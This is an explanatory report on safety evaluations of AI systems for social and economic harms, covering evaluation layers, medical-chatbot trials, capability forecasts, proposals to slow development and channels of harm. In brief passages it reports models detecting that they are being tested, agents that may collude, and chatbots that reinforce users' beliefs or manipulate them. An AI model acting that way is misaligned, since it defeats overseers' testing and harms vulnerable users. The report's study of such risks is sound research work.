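# Safety evaluations of AI systems: testing for social and economic risks

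## What a safety evaluation is and what it can measure

A safety evaluation is a systematic test or measurement of the harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is causing or could cause. AI companies run these evaluations before and after they release a product. Government institutes, universities and independent laboratories also run them. Much public attention goes to catastrophic risks, such as a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon. Social and economic risks are more ordinary and more widespread: a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants because of their race, a chatbot that persuades a sick person to stay at home, a scammer who uses a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, or a trade that stops hiring beginners. These harms depend on how people use a system, often very many people at once, so an evaluator who tests only the system will miss many of them.

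### The basic terms

The *model* is the trained network, a program that has learned from data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The *system* is the model together with the tools, instructions and setting in which people use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, makes a similar distinction. One model can be part of many systems. A nurse may use it through hospital software that supplies the patient's record, while a parent uses it through a phone app that does not. A good result for the nurse's system is therefore poor evidence about the parent's system.

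A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MedQA, for instance, is a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Every model gets the same questions, so evaluators can compare the models' error rates and easily repeat the test. In *red teaming*, people try to make a system misbehave and change their approach as they learn what works. This produces examples of misbehavior. If a red team gets a chatbot to recommend a lethal dose, it has shown that this can happen, but not how often it happens to ordinary users.

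*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps of a test with a set target. The evaluator picks a risk, translates it into something observable, measures that, and judges the result against some idea of what is "good", "fair" or "safe enough". However refined the test is, the last step still requires someone to make a value judgement, such as how many missed emergencies are too many.

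*Harm* is a loss that people or institutions suffer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) follows safety engineering in defining a *hazard* as a potential source of harm and *risk* as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. If a chatbot tends to mistake heart attacks for indigestion, that tendency is a hazard, and the death of a man who stayed at home because of it is a harm. Estimating the risk requires knowing how often such harms happen and how severe they are. Suppose that one medical conversation in 100,000 leads to a serious injury, and that people hold 10 million of these conversations a month. The expected toll is then 100 serious injuries a month. Both the injury rate and the number of conversations are invented here, and nobody could find the real figures by questioning the model alone.

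Safety engineers have traditionally used the word "hazard" for sources of physical or environmental damage and, increasingly, some psychological harm. Lost wages and unfair refusals don't fit this usage well, but some recent work broadens it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) lists among its hazards a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others.

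It also matters who does the testing. *First-party evaluation* is done by the system's developer, and *third-party evaluation* by someone else. *FLARE-AI* (2026) adds a second-party category for outsiders whom the developer hires, and reserves "third-party" for fully independent evaluators. The distinction helps readers interpret a company's claim of outside testing, because a hired tester may have seen more than an independent one but be less free to publish it. Independent testers are also not guaranteed access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

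### Three layers: capability, human interaction, systemic impact

Weidinger and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, sorted safety evaluations into three layers according to what the evaluator observes. At the *capability* layer, the evaluator examines the AI system and its technical parts, such as its outputs, training data and filters, without users. At the *human interaction* layer, the evaluator studies people as they use the system. At the *systemic impact* layer, the evaluator studies whatever the system has become part of, from a single clinic to a national economy. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and the boundaries between them are gradual.

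Chatbots that give medical advice show why testing at one layer cannot replace testing at another. Tests at the capability layer measure whether the advice is right. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had three doctors write ten scenarios in which a person at home must choose among five courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave the full scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. On average the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%.

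A product built for health can do badly on such a test too. OpenAI launched its consumer tool ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports how it handled 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, for a total of 960 responses. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions. But in 52% of emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, for example an appointment within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. That rate may not hold under other conditions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports a partial replication on other models, where exam-style questions and messages written as a patient would write them gave different failure rates. The replication did not include ChatGPT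 Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region, so it casts doubt on how widely the 52% applies but does not provide a new figure for the product.

Evaluations at the human interaction layer test whether people act well on the advice. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use one of the three models or to join a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet search or their own knowledge. People with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with 94.9% for the models alone. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one. Chatbot users and the control group did about equally well at choosing a course of action.

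The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, partly because users left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at choosing the correct ones. Neither MedQA scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do.

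All three models in that experiment are now old. A newer one may ask better questions and close some of the gap, but only another trial with people could establish that. Later trials do not always measure the same thing. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) covers an experiment that Google's Health App offered to 5,960 adults in the United States. People who used an agent designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment more often reported feeling prepared than people who used a plain chatbot. This is also a human-interaction study, but it compares one chatbot with another and measures how people felt right after the conversation, so a buyer cannot learn from it whether patients make better decisions.

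Changes in public health belong to the third layer, where there is little evidence. The closest study is a field experiment, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), in which researchers offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients and then examined the care they received. Only 17.1% of those patients took up the offer. Because the offer was random, the researchers could estimate the chatbot's effect on the patients who used it. Their visits were 27 percentage points less likely to end in a prescription and 16.1 points more likely to lead to a diagnostic test, and they were 7 points less likely to return within two weeks. Across everyone offered the chatbot, the effects were about a fifth as large.

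These are changes in what doctors do, so the experiment comes closer to measuring systemic impact than a quiz about symptoms does, but it still doesn't measure public health. Fewer antibiotics may be a gain, while more tests may catch disease early or may just cost money. To find out, researchers would have to track late diagnoses, hospital admissions and deaths across a whole population and separate the chatbots' effect from everything else that changed over the same years. This work is worthwhile because, as Weidinger and colleagues note, an effect too small to detect in individual users can still matter across a society. They suggest that forecasts and the record of comparable technologies can give a first indication before release.

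So far hardly anybody has done this for health chatbots. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, writes that "next to nothing" is known about patients who use general chatbots on their own initiative. According to *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure*, even in the more controlled setting of chatbots for diet, exercise and quitting smoking, almost no study reports whether the benefit lasts beyond a few months.

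### Where the testing has gone

Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, and assigned each to a layer. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% were capability tests, 9.1% studied human interaction and 5.3% measured systemic impact.

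The count is now out of date, and it always had limits. It covers only the studies one group of researchers knew about, and it gives a small benchmark the same weight as a national study of the labour market. It shows where the effort went, which is not quite the same as where the knowledge is. Still, the imbalance is so large that a few dozen overlooked studies probably wouldn't reverse it. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), a team that overlaps with the first, repeated the count in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, using a systematic search up to December 2023. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations and again found few that covered anything beyond the model.

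No one seems to have published a general count by layer since then. A 2025 count of published social impact evaluations, covered in a later section, groups them differently. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) comes close to an update for health chatbots. It classified 286 studies available by July 2025, and a study could fall into more than one class. Researchers judged the chatbot's outputs in 64.3% of the studies. In 15.7%, people used a chatbot as the researchers directed, and seven studies (2.4%) recorded people using one in their own way. The categories differ from the 2023 layers, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the order is similar.

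*Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that most safety evaluations still test models without regard to who is using them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) calls capability a poor proxy for human impact because models with similar scores can behave differently towards the same person.

Part of the explanation is who runs the evaluations. Weidinger and Isaac argue that developers are well placed to test capability, while public authorities and the companies that build applications are better placed to study users, and wider public bodies to assess effects on society. Developers publish a batch of tests with each major model, but these are mostly the tests they are equipped to run, so a ministry may wait a long time for them to measure unemployment or public trust.

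### Audit, impact assessment and certification

Three related activities are often called evaluations. An *audit* is a formal review of whether an organisation or system meets a standard or lives up to its own claims, and it may use safety evaluations as evidence. An *impact assessment* is a structured forecast of whom a system could affect, how badly, and what its operator will do about it, usually made before the system goes into use. *Certification* is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard.

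An audit or certificate does not always provide the assurance its name suggests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI system audits, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, though most of the studies were proposals rather than completed audits. The value of a certificate depends on what was assessed. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that such a certificate does not show that any particular product complies with the European Union's AI Act. For example, a hospital could buy a chatbot from a certified company and still have no evidence about the chatbot itself.

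### Who uses the results

Developers use evaluation results to decide what to fix and whether to release a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. Buyers use results to choose between products, but most cannot test an advanced model themselves. The paper argues that a shared independent assessment would save each buyer from having to try. It advocates more auditing, and several of its many authors work for organisations that carry out assessments, but this point is hard to dispute. Regulators need results they can compare between companies. For social and economic risks, they also need measurements from outside the companies, because no developer can see a whole labour market.

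Insurers want to know how often losses occur and how large they are, which a benchmark score does not measure. Without such figures, some prefer not to cover AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers preparing to exclude these risks from their policies. Courts are the last to consider evaluation results, after somebody has been hurt. The standard of care for deploying advanced AI is unsettled, and Brundage and colleagues expect a documented independent assessment to help a company show that it took reasonable care. The same document could help the injured party if the company knew about the hazard and released the system anyway.

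## How faster development changes the need for testing

All of these users need results before they make their decisions, and faster AI development makes that harder. When it released the first report of its scientific panel on AI in July, the United Nations (2026) said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well but may lose the chance to use it if they wait until it is conclusive. This problem is called the *evidence dilemma*. Bengio and colleagues point out that acting too soon is also a risk, because a government can entrench measures that don't work.

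More testing eases the dilemma because it brings the evidence forward. It is also a small commitment. A ministry that pays for an unnecessary trial has wasted some money, whereas an unnecessary law may stay in force for decades. The case for doing more tests as development speeds up depends on four premises:

1. AI capabilities and use are growing faster than evidence about harm.
2. Harm grows with capability, with autonomy (how much a system does without human supervision) and with the number of users.
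3. Some harms are costly to reverse once people and institutions have adopted the technology.
4. Tests can produce results in time to change decisions.

If any of these is false, the argument is much weaker. For example, governments could wait for ordinary research if they could easily undo whatever went wrong in the meantime.

### Are capabilities and use outrunning the evidence?

The best-known measure of the pace of AI development comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and calculates the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to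 seven months. Some forecasters favour the fast end of that range. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, reports that two of the three cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

Even people close to the measurements have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that her forecast looked too low by March because a model released two and a half months after the five-hour one had reached about 12 hours.

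Benchmark scores have risen just as steeply. The UN panel reports that the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. The top score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions chosen to be difficult for AI, it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

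When models score almost perfectly on a benchmark, testers can no longer use it to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. This is called *saturation*, and it also affects METR's tasks. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model with the 12-hour time horizon. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. Even if task length doubled every four months, it would take over a year to increase that much. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

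The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some of these times are based on only a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

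All of this concerns work that can mostly be checked automatically. Progress is slower on tasks that need judgement. In one of its newer tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. AI may help evaluators run tests and sort the results, but they can't yet rely on it to invent good tests as fast as developers build new models.

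New models arrive quickly, and the use of AI has grown quickly too. Anthropic released the two models in Cotra's comparison within three months of each other. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and the UN panel estimates that more than a billion people use conversational AI each week.

Evidence about harm has shown no comparable growth, and the earlier counts found few safety evaluations that covered more than the model itself. Speed is only part of the reason. The UN panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that few organisations have invested enough in measurement. UN News (2026) adds that more than 40 frameworks and ethical guidelines for governing AI already exist, but that people rarely test whether they work. The premise about pace therefore looks sound, but slower development would close only part of the gap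 because access and money would still be short.

### Abilities move into cheap models

AI abilities that are expensive at first usually become cheap soon afterwards. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

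Other measures show a much smaller fall in prices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year. What buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length before answering produce more text and companies charge for all of it. Zhu's results are sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination (models may have seen the answers in training) shifted the price index considerably, though it hardly changed the ranking of the models.

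Roodman and Bye track whichever model reaches a fixed score most cheaply, while Zhu tracks a whole market. A fraudster who needs a convincing letter in Polish can use the cheapest model able to write one, so Roodman and Bye's figure is probably the better guide to how quickly simple misuse becomes affordable. Zhu's figure may be more useful to a firm that wants an AI agent to do a day's bookkeeping.

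Abilities also spread to models that anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI, which published Roodman and Bye's estimate, reports in its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The UN panel points out that the makers of downloadable models cannot see how people use them or intervene to stop misuse. If an evaluator tests only this year's most expensive product, many people will encounter the same ability next year in an untested model, possibly without the original's safeguards. A testing programme therefore has to include cheap and downloadable models, even when they are less capable than the frontier.

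### Does harm grow with capability?

A model that is safer in each conversation can still cause more harm in total if people use it much more. In the invented medical example from the previous section, 10 million conversations a month led to 100 serious injuries. If a better model halves the injury rate but the number of conversations triples, there will be 150 serious injuries a month. The UN panel cites a report that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, so even small error rates in this area could affect many people.

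An agent that sends emails, moves money or edits records on its own gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake before it spreads than one whose every step is reviewed. The UN panel also warns that several agents may interfere with each other or collude, which testing one agent alone would not reveal. Agents have been measured much less than ordinary chatbots, so this part of the premise is plausible but not well tested.

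A more capable model may make fewer harmful errors, but it may also persuade people more effectively or give criminals more help. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists an early Epoch AI finding that cyber incidents have stayed flat since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Safeguards may have worked, defenders may also have improved, or attackers may need more time, but we can't tell which from the flat trend alone.

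The case that harm rises with the number of users is therefore strong, but the case that it rises with capability alone is weak. This makes testing more necessary. Since harm doesn't rise with capability in a fixed way, governments can't estimate it from benchmark scores, and testers have to measure it directly.

### Which harms are hard to undo

Some mistakes are easy to correct. A shop whose chatbot gives rude answers can switch it off the same afternoon. An employer can drop a biased hiring tool just as quickly, but this doesn't help the applicants it has already turned away, who may never learn why. Some losses are permanent. The UN panel reports documented deaths among the severe mental health incidents linked to chatbots that reinforce whatever a user believes. It also reports that sexual deepfakes now circulate more often online, and these images can't be reliably recalled once thousands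 of people have copied them.

Institutions can also become dependent on a system. If a benefits office replaces its caseworkers with software that treats some claimants unfairly, it must rehire and retrain people before it can go back. According to the UN panel, countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over the standards and safeguards that apply to their own citizens. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, cannot withdraw them.

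The premise is only that some harms are hard to reverse, which is difficult to dispute. It helps a government decide where to spend first, because testing before adoption is most valuable where the damage would last. For harms that an operator can detect and repair quickly, monitoring the system in use may be enough.

### Can the results arrive in time?

If the length of tasks AI systems can handle doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t/d*) over an evaluation lasting *t* months. For an evaluation that takes six months from start to publication, a seven-month doubling time gives a factor of 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, and a four-month doubling time gives 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If the best system could handle 12-hour tasks at the start, its successors can handle tasks of about 22 to 34 hours by publication. That is an increase from a day and a half of work to roughly three or four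 days.

| Time from start to publication | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.05-fold | 1.08-fold |
| Six months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| One year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| Two years | 11-fold | 64-fold |

These figures measure how far the best systems have advanced, not how wrong the evaluation has become. A sound finding about a model stays true of that model and matters for as long as people use it, but it goes out of date as evidence about the newest model. The British trial of medical chatbots is an example, since the models it tested are now old.

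A two-week test largely avoids the delay, since the frontier moves only 5% to 8% in that time. A developer can run one before a release, and a buyer can do so before signing a contract. Two weeks is long enough to send thousands of matched job applications through a screening tool and compare the results by race or sex, but far too short to find out whether companies have stopped hiring beginners or whether lonely people become more isolated after months with an AI companion.

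Slow studies can be made faster by preparing for them in advance. Part of a six-month evaluation is spent waiting for the harm to appear, and no one can shorten that wait. The rest is spent raising money, recruiting participants, obtaining ethical approval, agreeing on a scoring method and writing up the results. A public body could do much of this work beforehand. It could keep a panel of volunteers, publish its methods, and randomly assign some of the volunteers to a new model in the week it comes out. Repeating the same study on each major version would also show whether a problem is growing or shrinking.

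Testing can also continue after release, which the UN panel calls "continuous measurement". This means tracking how a system performs with real users and real tasks, through anonymised usage data, incident reports and users' own accounts. How current the evidence is then depends on how often someone collects it. Companies have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and for downloadable models there may be no usage data at all. Early results also need confirmation, because a burst of complaints may reflect a news story more than a change in the product.

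Test results can therefore arrive in time, but only if the evaluator chooses a method that can be finished before the decision and someone is ready to act on the results. Even then, the results may not be reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often detect that they are being tested.

### Models that the public never sees

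Many tests take place because a company is about to release a model. By then the company may have used it internally for months to write software, analyse data or help build the next model. Tests tied to public release therefore start late, and they never happen if the company doesn't release the model.

Internal use of AI may already be speeding up development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The public cannot check such figures against released models, and METR's November update covers only public models.

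A model used only inside a company can change how many people the company hires, or give it an advantage that competitors and regulators don't know about, even though it can't give the public bad medical advice. Regulators who learn about a model at this stage also have more time to prepare a study before its public release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes legislation that would require earlier risk assessments. According to the details quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a company would have to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, and government agencies or testers they license would also examine frontier models. The risks named in the quoted passage concern alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers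 intend), monitoring and security, so such a law would not by itself produce evidence about jobs or discrimination.

### The objection that institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find better ways to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

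This objection challenges the premise that harm grows with capability, and the part of the pace premise that concerns use. A billion people can use AI every week without their workplaces being reorganised around it. The UN panel similarly distinguishes having access to AI from building it into the way an organisation works. The objection is persuasive for effects that need such reorganisation, above all effects on jobs, where slow adoption slows the change. It is less persuasive for harms that reach people directly, such as a teenager's attachment to a chatbot or fraud using a cloned voice, because these can happen without any institution changing.

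There is still a case for testing. Kapoor and colleagues themselves plan to measure specific benefits and harms, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If institutions do set the pace of change, governments have more time to gather evidence, and they should gather more of it in hospitals, firms and schools.

### Proposals to slow development

Another response to the evidence dilemma is to slow AI development until the evidence catches up. People who favour this mostly accept that capabilities are outrunning the evidence. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable but wants a slower pace. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security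 and alignment. In the same passage, Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Six weeks is a short time for an evaluator. Even if every company stopped development for six weeks of a six-month evaluation, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would grow 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold by the end. Only one company delayed work, and its other research continued. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

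Stronger measures would give testers more time. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a delay of just four months for superintelligence, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose capping the share of computing power that companies devote to making models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI drives a runaway acceleration of its own progress, by a year, which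 is long enough for one or two careful trials. These estimates all come from forecasters at the AI Futures Project or from its model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Slowing AI development would give testers more time but also more work, since any limit needs a measurement to trigger it. Amodei's waiting period, as Lifland quotes it, would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so someone would have to define "significantly greater" and then measure whether a model qualifies. The cap that Larsen and Dean propose needs a different check. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the disclosures.

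Neither measurement would show whether a model treats job applicants fairly or whether its users lose money to fraud. A limit on future models would also leave current models in use.

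## Tracing the channels from an AI system to social and economic harm

AI models already in use can cause many kinds of harm, which call for different tests. Before choosing a test, an evaluator should write down the *channel of harm*, the chain of steps from an AI system's behaviour or use to a loss to people or institutions. A first draft may take only an afternoon and can prevent expensive mistakes, such as paying to test a chatbot's accuracy when the harm comes from how people interpret its answers.

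### Drawing a channel

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete scenario as containing the hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order (including what people do), the barriers that could stop them, and the final harm. For social and economic harms, it helps to also specify who is exposed and how long the loss takes to show, because these determine whom to study and for how long.

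Suppose a city council puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing benefit. One channel might look like this:

1. Source: the model learned the general rules but saw few cases of people whose income changes from month to month.
2. Behaviour or use: the chatbot tells a cleaner with irregular hours that she doesn't qualify, though she does.
3. People exposed: claimants who ask the chatbot instead of a caseworker, especially those with irregular earnings.
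4. Loss: she doesn't apply, and goes without £300 a month.
5. Delay: she falls behind on her rent within weeks, but the council may take a year to notice that applications have dropped.
6. Who could interrupt it: the developer could correct the answer, the council could have a caseworker check every "no", and an advice charity could tell her to apply anyway.

A capability test would give the chatbot a few hundred cases of irregular income and count the wrong answers. A human-interaction study would show whether claimants who get a wrong answer give up or check it elsewhere. A systemic-impact measurement would compare the city's applications with those in similar cities that have no chatbot. If caseworkers already check every "no", the council may learn most by testing how many of the chatbot's mistakes they catch.

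Engineers trace such chains in both directions. *Event tree analysis* starts from an event and branches forwards at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. *Fault tree analysis* works back from the loss to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The cleaner may fail to apply because the chatbot was wrong or because she misread a correct answer. Either way, she loses money only if nobody corrects her in time. If the council tests only the chatbot's accuracy, it will miss the risk that people misread correct answers.

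Both methods were first used on a large scale in a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Nuclear engineers can list in advance most of the ways a plant might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system, so evaluators should expect their first diagram to be incomplete and revise it when complaints or incident reports reveal a missing step. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. They leave job displacement and algorithmic bias out of their review, although they think some of its questions may apply to these harms too.

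It matters who helps trace these channels. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the planning stage determines which impacts get attention and which people the assessors consult. A caseworker will know things a developer may not, such as that claimants often share one phone or that the council's helpline closes at noon.

### Sorting by cause and by stage

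A whole testing programme needs a list of channels, and sorting them makes gaps easier to spot. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause. In *malicious use*, someone deliberately uses a system to do harm, for example by cloning a voice for a scam. In a *malfunction*, the system fails or behaves unexpectedly, for example by inventing a drug dose. *Systemic risks* come from widespread use across society and the economy, and can arise even when every system works as intended. Some assessments may use "systemic" differently. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

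Sorting channels by cause helps identify who could interrupt them. Developers can fix malfunctions, and developers, banks and police can all obstruct criminals. But perhaps no single company can prevent a systemic harm. Bengio and colleagues note that layers of safeguards mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks.

They also acknowledge that their categories overlap and don't cover everything. For instance, manipulation may be deliberate, as in a political campaign, or an unintended result of an app designed to keep people talking. Their 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, and it has no section on financial instability or market power. An institution's lawful use of a working system is also hard to categorize. If a warehouse uses AI to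 time its workers' every movement, there is no crime or malfunction, and one warehouse is too small to count as a society-wide deployment.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI follows AI through five stages: technology, access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. Technology determines what AI can do, and access determines who could use it. Adoption means organisations build AI into their work, which takes skills, data and new procedures. AI then diffuses unevenly across firms, sectors and countries, which shapes productivity, wages and jobs.

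The chain of stages helps an evaluator decide when and where to look. If few accountancy firms have adopted AI, a fall in accounting jobs probably has another cause. If many firms have just adopted it, a labour ministry can survey them now instead of waiting for the unemployment figures. The panel adds that new firms built around AI can enter the market, so a survey of established employers may miss part of the change.

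However, fraud and other harms that reach people directly skip most of the stages, and the victim may never have used AI. The chain also ends in economic outcomes, so it leaves out humiliation and grief, which the panel covers elsewhere in its report. It also runs in one direction, although outcomes can affect the earlier stages. For example, a company that earns more from AI can buy more computing power, improve its models and charge others more for access.

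### The main channels

The table below lists ten channels and the layers at which an evaluator can measure each one. When a channel is listed with two layers, a test at one of them usually covers just part of the channel.

| Channel | How the harm comes about | Where it can be measured |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A system treats similar people differently because of race, sex or another characteristic | Capability, using matched cases; human interaction, if a person makes the final decision |
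| Abusive content | Someone uses a system to make sexual, threatening or defamatory material about a person | Capability, for what the system will produce; systemic impact, for the number of victims |
| Privacy loss | A system reveals or infers personal information | Capability; human interaction, for what users disclose |
| Manipulation | A system changes people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness | Human interaction; systemic impact, for effects on elections or public trust |
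| Dependence and loss of skill | People rely on a system for work or company and lose abilities or human contact | Human interaction, over months or years |
| Bad advice | People act on a wrong answer, or misunderstand a correct one | Capability, for the answer; human interaction, for what people do |
| Job and wage loss | Employers need fewer people for some tasks, or pay them less | Systemic impact |
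| Fraud and cyber losses | Criminals deceive more people or break into more computers at lower cost | Capability, for the help a system gives; systemic impact, for the losses |
| Financial instability | Many firms rely on similar models and make the same mistake at the same time | Capability, for how alike the models are; systemic impact, for the effect on markets |
| Market power | A few firms control chips, computing power or models and dictate prices and terms | Systemic impact |

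These channels differ greatly in how strong the evidence is and how far laws cover them. Testing an AI system alone cannot measure job losses, wage losses or harm from market power. A capability test may show that a model can draft contracts, but whether law firms then hire fewer trainees depends on the firms, their clients and the price of the service.

### How channels interact

Harm through one channel often worsens harm through another. If a system leaks someone's address, bank and recent purchases, a fraudster can use those details to make a convincing phone call. Dependence may make people easier to manipulate. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI-generated content persuades people more when they interact with a system for longer and in more personal ways. Loss of skill may make bad advice more dangerous, because fewer people can recognise it. Some researchers cited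 in the same report worry that this could eventually weaken human oversight in critical sectors, though the evidence for society-wide effects is still speculative.

Market power can lead to financial instability if most banks rent the same model. The UN panel warns that abusive content can damage public debate when it causes women journalists to withdraw. The panel also describes the "liar's dividend", where the existence of deepfakes lets a guilty person dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Counting deepfakes would miss this harm, because it comes from people disbelieving real evidence.

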